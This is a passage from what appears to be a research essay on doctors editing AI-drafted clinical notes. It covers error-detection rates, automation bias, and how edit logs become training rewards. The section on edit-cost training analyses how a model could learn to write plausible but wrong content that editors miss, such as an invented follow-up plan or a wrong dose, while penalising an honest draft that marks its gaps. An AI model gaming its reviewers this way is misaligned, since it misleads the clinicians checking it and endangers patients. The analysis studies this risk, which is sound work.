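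The figure of 55% is realistic for clinical notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tested an ambient scribe made by Suki, which all the authors list as an affiliation. They used recordings of 97 outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, the scribe and a recruited specialist who hadn't been there each wrote a note from the recording. Two clinicians then reviewed both notes, with access to the recording but without knowing which note was the scribe's.

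The reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the specialist's in 39%, and had no preference in the rest. Yet they found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the visit, in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. They scored the AI notes as more thorough and better organised, and the specialists' notes as more accurate, more succinct and more consistent. Averaged across all criteria, the specialists' notes scored slightly higher, at 4.25 out of 5 against 4.20.

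The methods describe no editing by the reviewers, so they only judged the notes, like the clinicians who compare notes for Abridge. Some may use a scribe in their own practice and habitually read notes as an editor would, but the study did not depend on that. Excluding ties, they chose the AI note 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives AI notes a reward about 0.19 higher, even though they contained more hallucinations. A developer could therefore reward less accurate notes even without an edit-and-approve workflow.

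The result still doesn't prove that the reviewers traded accuracy for thoroughness. The published figures don't show how they voted when they found a hallucination in the AI note, and their preference for AI notes may have come mostly from the 69% without one. Better organisation could also explain part of that preference. Only one specialist per field wrote the comparison notes, so the verdicts also depended on that specialist's style. Reviewers in paediatrics and in obstetrics and gynaecology tended to favour the specialist.

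UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a broader comparison of AI and human notes. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, led by Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington, had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing their origin, using a version of Palm and colleagues' questionnaire. The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

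Differences in the recordings may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. NEJM Clinician reports that in the study of 11 products, two of the five recordings had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and one came from a visit where both people wore masks. The Suki study left out recordings with audio too poor to transcribe. It also tested only one product, and some of the 11 in the other study may have been much weaker.

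Reddy and colleagues' result is good evidence against the idea that clinicians generally prefer AI notes, but weaker evidence against the idea that they prefer thorough ones. The AI notes in that study scored worse than the human notes on accuracy and especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Because the human notes were both more accurate and more thorough, raters never had to choose between the two qualities. To find out how much accuracy people will give up for thoroughness, researchers would have to build pairs of notes in which one is more thorough and the other more accurate.

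### Doctors who wanted shorter drafts

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch. For others, they edited a draft by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, or told the model what to change. Later, the same surgeons scored their colleagues' answers without knowing which method each colleague had used.

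When they edited drafts directly, the surgeons changed only 34 of 144, mostly making them shorter. They made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions, and the edited drafts shrank from an average of 356 characters to 264. When they judged answers, however, they rated the AI-based ones higher than the handwritten ones for accuracy, completeness and safety. The AI-based answers averaged about 340 characters, and the handwritten ones only 90.

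The surgeons cut text when they edited and gave higher marks to longer answers when they judged, which seems to reverse the concern about editors. But cutting a sentence takes little work, and most of what they cut was repetition, unnecessary detail or a closing line telling the patient to consult a doctor. Someone can dislike padding and still be annoyed when a draft leaves out something the patient needs. Across the two conditions with AI drafts, the surgeons also added missing or local information 43 times, such as advice to avoid dust and sunlight after the operation.

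Their complaints about long drafts fit the view that editors want a draft to cover the task and resent anything more. One surgeon described the drafts as "a maze of information" and said that it took thought to decide what to add and what to delete. Judges have less reason to mind the extra length because they don't have to cut it. The prospect of editing may therefore make people stricter about padding.

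Surgeons took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds on average when they started from a draft. But when they changed the draft, they took 50 seconds, so nearly all of the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. This gives a busy editor a strong reason to like a draft that seems good enough to approve as it is.

Some surgeons approved drafts they disagreed with. One would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before taking a head bath, which wets the eyes, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". In a log of edits, that approval would look the same as full agreement or an error the surgeon had missed.

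## How many errors do editors catch?

Doctors who edit AI drafts often miss most of the plausible errors. In the most direct test, they caught about a third. The rate depends heavily on the kind of error. In one hospital trial, doctors removed 82% of the unsupported statements in AI drafts but corrected only 27% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

Researchers measure the share of errors that editors catch either by planting errors in the draft or by comparing the draft and the final version with the source. In a weaker design, raters score only the edited text, which shows roughly how many errors remain but not what share the editor caught.

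### Faulty replies to patients

In a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts had serious faults:

- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
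- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

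For each faulty draft, seven to nine doctors sent the reply unedited. At least four more must therefore have edited the draft but left the fault in. A log would record those replies as edited, so an edit isn't good evidence that a doctor checked the draft thoroughly.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one faulty reply.

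Four faults is a small sample, and a different four could have given quite a different rate. The setting could also have raised or lowered the rate. These doctors had never met the patients and nobody would come to harm, so they may have read less carefully than usual. But they also knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting, which may have made them more careful. Neither report mentions a comparison group that answered the same messages without AI, so we can't tell how often doctors would have overlooked the blood clot or the ketoacidosis on their own.

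### Some errors are much easier to notice

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports separate detection rates for two kinds of error. The trial randomly assigned 153 children in a paediatric emergency department either to discharge papers that staff assembled from templates or to papers that a language model drafted and a doctor edited. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

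The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had added 22 statements without support in the record, and the doctors removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only 6. With so few errors of each kind, the underlying correction rates could plausibly lie between 61% and 93% for the additions and between 13% and 48% for the abbreviations, but these ranges don't overlap.

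The difference makes sense given what a doctor has to do to notice each error. A doctor who examined the child an hour ago will probably be surprised by a symptom nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it looks like a medical term and appears where the reader expects one. "MS" in a clinical note can mean mitral stenosis, multiple sclerosis or mental status, and the doctor has to stop and think about a phrase that reads well to see that the model picked the wrong meaning.

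The errors left in the final records did little measurable harm. Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 records to be seriously consequential, and families in the two groups understood the child's care about equally well. But 117 cases are too few to rule out rare serious harm, and nobody tracked the children's health long term.

A single detection rate for "AI errors" is therefore not very informative. If a new model makes fewer obvious errors but just as many hard-to-spot ones, editors will catch a smaller share of its errors, even if they read as carefully as before.

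### Hospital summaries that needed less editing

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied a longer kind of text, the hospital course, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. This part of a discharge summary describes what happened to the patient between admission and discharge. For each of 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health in New York, the researchers took the hospital course the patient's own doctors had written and generated a second one with a tool built into the hospital's record system.

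Ten residents (doctors in training) then edited both versions in a timed simulation. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each text, and the researchers didn't tell them which one the AI had written. The researchers instructed them to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (false or invented content).

| Average per text | AI draft | Doctors' draft |
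| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The residents cut about the same amount from both kinds of draft but added far less to the AI drafts. The cost model predicts this saving for a complete draft, because the editor doesn't have to write it.

Eight senior hospital doctors then made 200 pairwise comparisons of the edited versions, again without knowing their origin. On a scale from −10 to 10, the texts that began as AI drafts scored an average of 3.00 points higher for completeness and 0.98 points lower for freedom from confabulations. The raters found the doctor-written version freer of confabulations in 52 comparisons and the AI-based version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129.

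The finished texts that took less editing were more complete but less accurate. The accuracy gap is modest. In 43 of the 52 comparisons, the doctors' version was only slightly better, and two raters judging the same pair often gave different scores.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from poor checking. Nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the AI drafts may have started with more confabulations, and the residents may have caught the same share in both kinds of draft. The tool ran on 2023 models that could read only a limited amount of text at once, and it worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. The raters attributed many confabulations to this misordering and to awkward wording. Small and colleagues also acknowledge that a three-minute limit may have let through more errors than usual.

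In their abstract, they interpret the lower share of edited text as a sign that the AI drafts were of higher quality. The raters' scores support this only in part. The overall score, the sum of the four ratings, didn't differ significantly between the two versions because the lead in completeness offset the deficits in accuracy and conciseness. A hospital that looked only at the overall score, or only at the amount of editing, would have no reason to suspect that accuracy had suffered.

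### Automation bias

Researchers often attribute results like these to automation bias, which Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes as the tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes. William Small, who led the NYU study, told the magazine that users need to know which errors AI tends to make and that it can persuade them its output is correct.

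People miss errors in human writing too, so a missed error alone doesn't show this bias. To show it, researchers have to vary the automated help and see whether similar people then overlook more errors. The NYU study gives only weak evidence because the residents didn't know which draft the AI had written. Some may have recognised its style. If they didn't, whatever made them less careful must have been in the text itself, such as its fluency or its tidy coverage of the whole stay.

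*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a proper test, well before hospitals used language models to write notes. Eighteen clinicians from nine American institutions each spent about eight hours marking medical terms in clinical notes and matching every term to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The researchers varied the amount and quality of the software's help.

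With one form of help, the clinician picked out a term and the software listed ten possible matches. The clinicians usually noticed when the right match was missing and searched for it themselves. They accepted a poor substitute mainly when they had good reason to expect the list to include the right match.

With the other form, the software had already marked some terms and filled in their matches. The clinicians still corrected wrong matches, but they were slightly more reluctant to overrule the software about which words to mark, and they took less initiative in adding terms it had left out. Afterwards, they told the researchers they thought they had been thorough. Clinicians who were better at the task to begin with were no less prone to these lapses, so hiring more skilled editors may not solve the problem.

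Marking terms is simpler than correcting prose, but the second form of help has the same structure as an edit-and-approve workflow: a person starts from a page that software has already filled in. The clinicians' labels were also meant to train models. Levy and colleagues warn that if people mostly repeat a model's suggestions, the next model will learn from its predecessor's output and grow more confident in its errors.

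Medical Economics lists other possible explanations for the missed errors in Biro's study, including confirmation bias, fatigue and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the draft has suggested a plausible one. Biro and colleagues also point out that most of the drafts were fine, which may have made the doctors less vigilant as they went along. That could be a sensible response rather than a bias, because in Lijo's model of checking, someone who believes that errors are rare is right to check quickly. If the Baltimore-Washington doctors believed this, they were badly mistaken, since more than a fifth of their drafts were faulty, but nobody had told them the error rate.

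Giving people accurate information about the error rate should help if they check too little because they misjudge it, but may not help if a fluent draft makes them less careful regardless of what they believe about the error rate.

### What a small number of edits means

Editors may make few corrections because the drafts are good or because they miss errors. If a hospital's editors make 0.3 corrections per note, the drafts may average 0.3 errors each and the editors catch them all, or the drafts may average one error each and the editors catch 30% of them.

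Figures from the University of California, Davis show how hard this is to untangle with real data. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, evaluated a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts for faults:

| Fault | Share of rated drafts |
| --- | --- |
| Accidental omission | 18.0% |
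| Hallucination (something nobody said) | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion (something said, but misattributed or wrong for the note) | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |

The doctor noticed no fault in about two-thirds of the drafts. In 5.3%, the doctor found at least one fault that could do serious harm if left in. One draft, for example, added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 drafts in the pilot had a fault this serious.

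The company that supplied the scribe separately counted edits in 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched. These figures would be reassuring if the untouched notes were the faultless ones, but if doctors left notes alone regardless of quality, about 46 of the 143 would have contained a fault. The pilot data don't show which is closer to the truth, because Taylor didn't match faults to edits. The doctors rated drafts from their own visits, so the faults they overlooked are missing from the table too.

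Heavy editing is just as ambiguous. Ear, nose and throat doctors gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score. Yet in the 21 notes from their specialty that had edit data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors did. Individual doctors changed anywhere from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words on average. Some of this spread reflects the specialties, but the same scribe is unlikely to have written nearly perfect notes for one doctor and mostly useless ones for another.

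*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who use Abridge's scribe, which help explain such edits. Many describe correcting real errors, such as a transplant that the draft attributed to the patient instead of the patient's spouse. But they also edit for billing, legal protection and style. One changes "black stool" to "melena", the medical term. A neurosurgeon adds the number of weeks of physical therapy that an insurer wants to see before approving an operation. The change from "due to" to "likely due to" can be a legal precaution, even though it looks like the correction of an overconfident claim.

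Taylor suggests watching for changes in the share of heavily edited and unedited notes as an early sign that doctors have become less vigilant. That seems sensible, since a doctor who goes from changing 20% of words to 2% within a month deserves a closer look. But a better model would also reduce edits, so someone would still have to check a sample of signed notes against the recordings.

### Edits that leave the draft no better

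Google's g-AMIE study gives some reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that an editor who finds a fault improves the text by changing it. In the study (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*), actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. They described their symptoms in a text chat to g-AMIE, an AI system that takes a medical history but is not allowed to give individual advice. g-AMIE then drafted a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

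Experienced primary care doctors reviewed the drafts alongside the full transcript, edited them and decided whether to send the message. The researchers asked these overseers to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants went through the same scenarios under the same rules. The overseers didn't know who had produced each draft.

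They approved g-AMIE's message, often after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. They did check the drafts, since across the study they thought an average of 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. The researchers read the edits and found that some removed confabulations, and an automatic count by Google's model Gemini suggested that these were about as common in drafts by people. But no one counted how many confabulations the drafts had contained, so a detection rate can't be calculated from this result.

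Independent doctors scored the notes before and after editing. They saw no clear gain in accuracy or readability. The effect on the diagnoses was worse:

| Effect of the overseer's edits on diagnostic quality, out of 60 scenarios | g-AMIE's drafts |
| --- | --- |
| Improved it | 4 |
| Made no difference | 43 |
| Reduced it | 13 |

The overseers helped more when the drafts were weaker. They improved the diagnostic quality of 12 of the 60 drafts by early-career doctors and 10 of the 60 by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An automated rater judged g-AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% and 63.3% for the two human groups, so overseers had fewer wrong diagnoses to fix in g-AMIE's drafts and more correct ones that they could make worse. The raters had also given fewer than 1% of the unedited g-AMIE sections a negative score for accuracy, so editing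 could hardly raise it.

Still, the overseers found much to correct in notes that other doctors considered accurate. Some of their edits were a matter of taste, such as deleting the reasoning behind a list of possible diagnoses to shorten the note. The independent raters approved of the overseers' final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and they usually complained that the overseers hadn't edited the notes appropriately. The overseers were new to both the software and the workflow, and Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

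Editing can lower completeness too. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in South Korea edited 300 AI drafts of discharge notes, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Raters gave the drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the edited versions 4.23. Notes the same physicians wrote without AI scored lower still, at 4.03. The edited notes also scored higher than those notes for correctness, at 4.38 compared with 4.20.

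### Do editors notice omissions more easily than errors?

The cost model assumed that editors catch 90% of gaps but only 40% of wrong guesses. Biro's results don't support such a large difference. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that the doctors in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison covers only four faults. The medicine's name and the vaccine advice seem to be the objective errors, and the two missed emergencies seem to be the omissions.

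Those two omissions were also hard to spot. The reply about the child with ketoacidosis was a complete message about stomach bugs, with no obvious gap where a warning should have been, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed what was wrong. A missing follow-up plan is easier to notice because doctors expect one in every note. An editor might well catch 90% of omissions like that and 30% of missing warnings.

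Even the omission of a plainly stated fact can be hard to notice, because clinical notes repeat information. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in a set of notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. If a draft leaves out an examination finding but still refers to it in the diagnosis, the note reads normally, and the editor would have to ask where the finding came from to notice the omission.

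AI models that check notes show a much stronger asymmetry than Biro's doctors did. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an AI judge a sound note and a flawed copy of it. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to omissions leaving no text to examine. The same should be true for people, but a doctor can compare the note with a routine and often with a memory of the visit.

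Two of the other studies suggest that omissions survive editing. In Levy's experiment, clinicians were less inclined to add what was missing when software had already filled in the page. The NYU residents typed 82% more characters into the doctors' drafts than into the AI drafts, but the doctors' versions were still less complete after editing. The edited AI drafts still contained more confabulations than the edited doctors' drafts.

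The detection rate for omissions also depends on what counts as an omission. Fox and colleagues took 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations and checked them against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Most of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. This standard would count a detail as missed even if the doctor left it out because it didn't matter, whereas the doctors at UC Davis reported only what they would have included themselves. Neither standard is wrong, but detection rates based on one can't be compared with rates based on the other.

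### The two drafts again, with lower detection rates

In the epilepsy example, draft A contains the model's guess at the follow-up plan, and draft B leaves the plan out. If editors catch 30% of wrong guesses and 30% of gaps, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the editor's preference weakens but doesn't disappear.

| | Editor's time | Users' loss | Total (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
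| Draft A | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.77 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 30 = 6.30 | 7.07 |
| Draft B, gap unmarked | 0.3 × 5 = 1.50 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.50 | 5.00 |
| Draft B, gap marked | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

Draft B now takes the editor about twice as long as draft A, down from five times as long. It takes less time than before because the editor overlooks most of the gaps and so doesn't fill them. The editor would switch to draft B only if they noticed fewer than about 15% of gaps. The total time for everyone with draft A has risen from 6.26 to 7.07 minutes.

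Marking the gap now adds 3.5 minutes to the editor's expected work instead of half a minute, because the editor has to write the missing plan, and without the mark they would usually not have noticed it was missing. An editor who chooses between drafts only by how much work they take would therefore object most to marks on the gaps they are least likely to find themselves.

The kind of error also matters, because the two rates from the emergency department fall on either side of 56%, the catch rate above which draft A is better overall. Draft A's total would be about 2.9 minutes if a wrong plan were as easy to spot as the unsupported additions there, and about 7.3 minutes if it were as hard to spot as the wrong abbreviations.

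An unmarked gap isn't always the less harmful flaw, either. A missing warning about ketoacidosis could do far more harm than the assumed 5 minutes' worth, since nobody would know to phone and ask. If both detection rates are 30%, draft A is better than the unmarked draft B once an unnoticed gap does more than about 8 minutes' worth of harm.

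## How do edits and approvals become a reward, and what does that reward miss?

An editing log records what editors changed, but not the errors they missed. A developer can train a model on the log in three ways. The model can imitate the approved text, learn to prefer it to the draft, or learn to write drafts that need fewer changes. None of these teaches the model to avoid errors that editors miss, and the third can reward it for making errors that are harder to notice.

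Misra and colleagues derive all three from the same record of context, draft and edited text. In another version of the epilepsy note, the doctor prescribed 500 mg of Keppra, but the draft says 750 mg and leaves out the follow-up plan. The editor adds a 12-word plan ("See in epilepsy clinic in six weeks, with repeat blood tests beforehand") and signs the note without noticing the wrong dose.

### Three ways to learn from one edit

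The context (here the transcript) is x, the draft is y, and the signed note is y′. As in DPO, π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y given x, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, makes the signed notes as probable as possible. It maximises the average over all notes of

log π(y′|x)

This quantity sums over every word in the note, and the words the editor typed count no more than the words they left alone. The model therefore learns to write both the follow-up plan and 750 mg. If the plan came from the doctor's memory rather than the recording, the model also learns to write plans it has no basis for.

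The preference route treats the signed note as chosen and the draft as rejected. With DPO, training maximises the average of

log σ( β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )

The wrong dose appears in both notes. If it comes before the added plan, it contributes the same amount to both halves of the formula and cancels exactly. If it comes after, it cancels only approximately, but nothing in the pair favours 500 over 750. A draft that the editor signs unchanged has no effect on training, because the two halves are equal.

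For the third route, the developer computes an edit cost c = Δ(y, y′), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the signed note. Here that is 12 words. A cost model f(x, y) learns to predict c from the context and the draft alone, and reinforcement learning then minimises the average of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The editor's work on five versions of the draft shows what this route rewards:

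| Draft | What the editor does | Edit cost (words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right dose, right plan | Signs | 0 |
| Wrong dose, no plan | Adds the plan, misses the dose | 12 |
| Wrong dose, no plan | Adds the plan, corrects the dose | 13 |
| Right dose, gap marked | Replaces the mark with the plan | 12 |
| Wrong dose, invented plan | Misses both errors and signs | 0 |

The editor changes nothing in either the best draft or the worst one, but adds 12 words to the honest draft that marks its missing plan. Even when the editor catches the wrong dose, correcting it changes only one word, so a dangerous error counts one-twelfth as much as a missing plan.

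In Misra and colleagues' theory, when the logs leave it uncertain how much editors would change a draft, training assumes the most editing that fits the data. This safeguard protects against drafts unlike any in the logs. It wouldn't help with invented plans that editors have seen many times and rarely corrected, because the estimated amount of editing would be low, with little uncertainty.

In their experiments, they also divide the edit distance by the length of the draft. The same 12-word addition then counts half as much in a draft twice as long. If editors don't cut padding, a model could lower this normalized distance by adding some.

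### What "optimal" means in this theory

Different editors may change the same draft in different ways, so the theory works with the expected edit cost c(x, y), the average over the changes they might make. It defines the optimal model as

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The formula starts from the probability that the frozen model gives each draft and lowers it more for drafts that need more editing. "Optimal" thus means least edited, within the limits set by the drift penalty. Accuracy matters only to the extent that editors correct what is inaccurate.

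Suppose the error rate and detection rate are both still 30%, as in the last version of the two-draft example, and fixing a wrong guess means replacing all 12 words. The expected edit is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 12 = 1.08 words for the guess, compared with 12 for a marked gap. With β set to 5 words, the optimal model's odds of writing the guess instead of the marked gap are about nine times the starting model's. If the guess were wrong every time, the expected edit would be 3.6 words, and the odds would still be more than five times the starting model's.

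The theory also needs an assumption about editors, which Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

Here q(y′|x, y) is the probability that an editor who receives y turns it into y′. If the optimal model is ten times as likely to write y′ as y, then editors must be ten times as likely to turn y into y′ as to turn y′ into y. Under this assumption, pairs of drafts and edited texts follow the Bradley-Terry rule, and a text scores higher when its expected edit cost is lower. This justifies using DPO on such pairs, but it also means that the preference route and the cost route both optimize for the least-edited text.

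The balance equation is hard to satisfy when edits differ greatly in size. Its left side depends on how often editors make a change, and its right side depends on how many words the change takes. An editor might correct wrong doses and fill in missing plans equally reliably, although correcting a dose takes one word and filling in a plan takes 12. The equation can hold for both only if the starting model's probabilities happen to offset that difference in length. Misra and colleagues give an example in which the equation does hold, but every edit in it is the same size.

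They also assume that an editor has at least some chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best possible text in a single edit. Even with more data, a model trained by imitation can then remain worse than the optimal one, and their bound on this gap grows as γ shrinks. That fits the example, since an editor who repairs only part of a draft leaves the remaining faults for the model to copy.

### Experiments with simulated users

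Misra and colleagues tested these ideas on summary and email tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). That paper used GPT-4 to simulate the user, while the newer experiments used another language model, Qwen3 32B. It received the draft, the source article and a description of a personal style, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and edited the draft to match. The model in training, Llama 3.1 8B, never saw the description and had to learn the style from 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails.

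Some training data came from a "strong" user, who applied every preference in the description, and some from a "weak" user, who applied a random selection each time. The researchers then tested each trained model on 200 new tasks with a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower numbers mean less editing:

| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
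| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the training edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than imitation when the edits came from the weak user. But models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

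These results show that a model can learn a style from edits, but they provide little evidence about accuracy, which the researchers didn't measure. A simulated user with the source article could have corrected a false statement, but its job was to enforce a style. The weak user also poorly represents an editor who misses plausible errors. It skipped preferences at random, so each one eventually appeared in the edits, whereas real editors tend to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly.

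The researchers didn't train a model to reduce edit cost, which they found hard to implement, but they used edit cost to compare the methods. The last method in the table also used it during the test to decide which trained model should write the next draft. A developer who trained only by imitation could still end up favouring hidden errors by using edit cost to choose among trained models.

### Edit cost in machine translation

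Translation researchers trained systems to reduce the editing their output needed long before language models drafted clinical notes. Their measure, human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), dates from 2006. According to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), a person finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts that turn the system's output into an acceptable translation. HTER is that number divided by the number of words in the acceptable translation. If a translation needs three changes to become an acceptable sentence of 20 words, its HTER is 15%.

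In *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) tuned a translation system directly to lower HTER. They hired 16 professional translators for each of two language pairs, English-German and French-English. The translators corrected finished drafts for part of the work and typed with live suggestions from the system for the rest. Retuning on the corrections to finished drafts lowered HTER on new English-German sentences from 41.1% to 40.3%. Retuning on the interactive work, with extra information from the translators' activity logs, lowered it from 44.1% to 42.4% for English-German and from 28.3% to 26.4% for French-English.

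Results were less consistent when the output was compared with independent human translations. BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two translations share, rose from 39.3 to 40.3 for French-English but fell from 23.1 to 21.7 for English-German. Green and colleagues attribute the fall to shorter output, and they note that systems tuned to edit distance tend to produce short translations.

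This tendency seems to contradict the worry that penalising edits favours complete drafts. But editors have to delete superfluous words, so a system that is unsure whether a word belongs can save editing by leaving it out. Penalising edits rewards whatever editors leave alone. Many editors cut more than they add, as the eye surgeons and the NYU residents did, and a model trained to reduce their work would probably first learn to write less padding. It would learn to fill gaps with guesses only if editors usually fill the gaps they find and often miss wrong guesses.

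The amount of editing a text needs may also not reflect its quality, even when editors catch every error. One translation in *MLQE-PE* (2020), a collection of rated and corrected machine translations, was rated badly but needed only one new word, like the product review that lacked "not".

Edits also depend on who makes them. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), experts in language technology had HTER scores more than ten points higher than people from the translation profession, perhaps because translators know the usual guidelines for this kind of editing. Even specialists disagree about which edits reflect personal preference. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to sort 25 simulated edits into general improvements and personal preferences. Three judged each edit, and all three agreed on only 16 of the 25.

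Finally, an edited text depends on the draft it came from. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) examined 24,220 English-Hindi translations that people at Amazon had corrected. The corrected version was closer to the old system's draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to a newer model's translation in 23.7%. This matters to a developer who scores a new model by how closely it matches old signed texts. They also compared seven ways of training the newer model on these corrections. The version that most often passed all seven quality checks was the least similar to the corrected texts on three of four measures. The version trained by imitation was the most similar on three of the four measures, but it barely improved on the checks.

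### Approval and "usable" rates

Approval is the simplest signal and often the least informative. Doctors eventually sign almost every note, so a reward of 1 for a signed note and 0 for a rejected one would hardly vary. A reward for notes signed without changes would vary more, but a perfect note and one with errors the doctor missed would still get the same reward, as they would under a penalty for edits.

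Some organisations count a draft as a success even when the editor had to correct it. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, tested an agent that searches for evidence of what medical researchers' work has achieved. Two staff members at the University of Illinois Chicago reviewed 507 findings about ten researchers and marked each one as accepted, edited or rejected. The study's "usable rate" was 81.7%, the share of findings that both reviewers accepted or edited. Both accepted 75% without changes, so about 7% of all findings counted as usable even though at least one reviewer had corrected them.

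Arvan and colleagues count an edited finding as usable because it still goes into the record once someone has fixed a detail. That makes sense for an office that wants to know whether the agent saves work, and they also report the stricter figure. But the corrections included wrong values and overstated claims. If a developer used the usable rate as a reward, the model would get full credit for findings with those errors, even though the reviewers had caught them.

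The agent's design follows the same reasoning about effort as the model of the two drafts. Rejecting a finding takes little effort, editing one takes more and adding a missing one takes the most, so the designers made the agent propose findings generously. The reviewers added none. As acknowledged in the study, this doesn't show that the findings were complete, because the reviewers judged only what was on the list. They spent a median of 14 minutes on each researcher, or roughly 19 seconds per finding, including the time to open the source.

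Rewarding the usable rate would push a model the other way, toward proposing only a few safe findings, because every rejected finding lowers the rate while a missing one has no effect. Rewarding shorter reviewing time would favour the long list if reviewers had to search for whatever was missing. Both measures are meant to show whether the agent is useful, but training on them would produce quite different agents.

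### Predicting which drafts need an edit

Editing logs can also help decide which outputs a person should check. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, consider a company that can't afford to have an editor review every AI response. They write η(z) for the probability that the editor would change response z, and c(z) for the cost of reviewing it. They prove that the best policy sends a response to the editor when

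η(z) > α + β·c(z)

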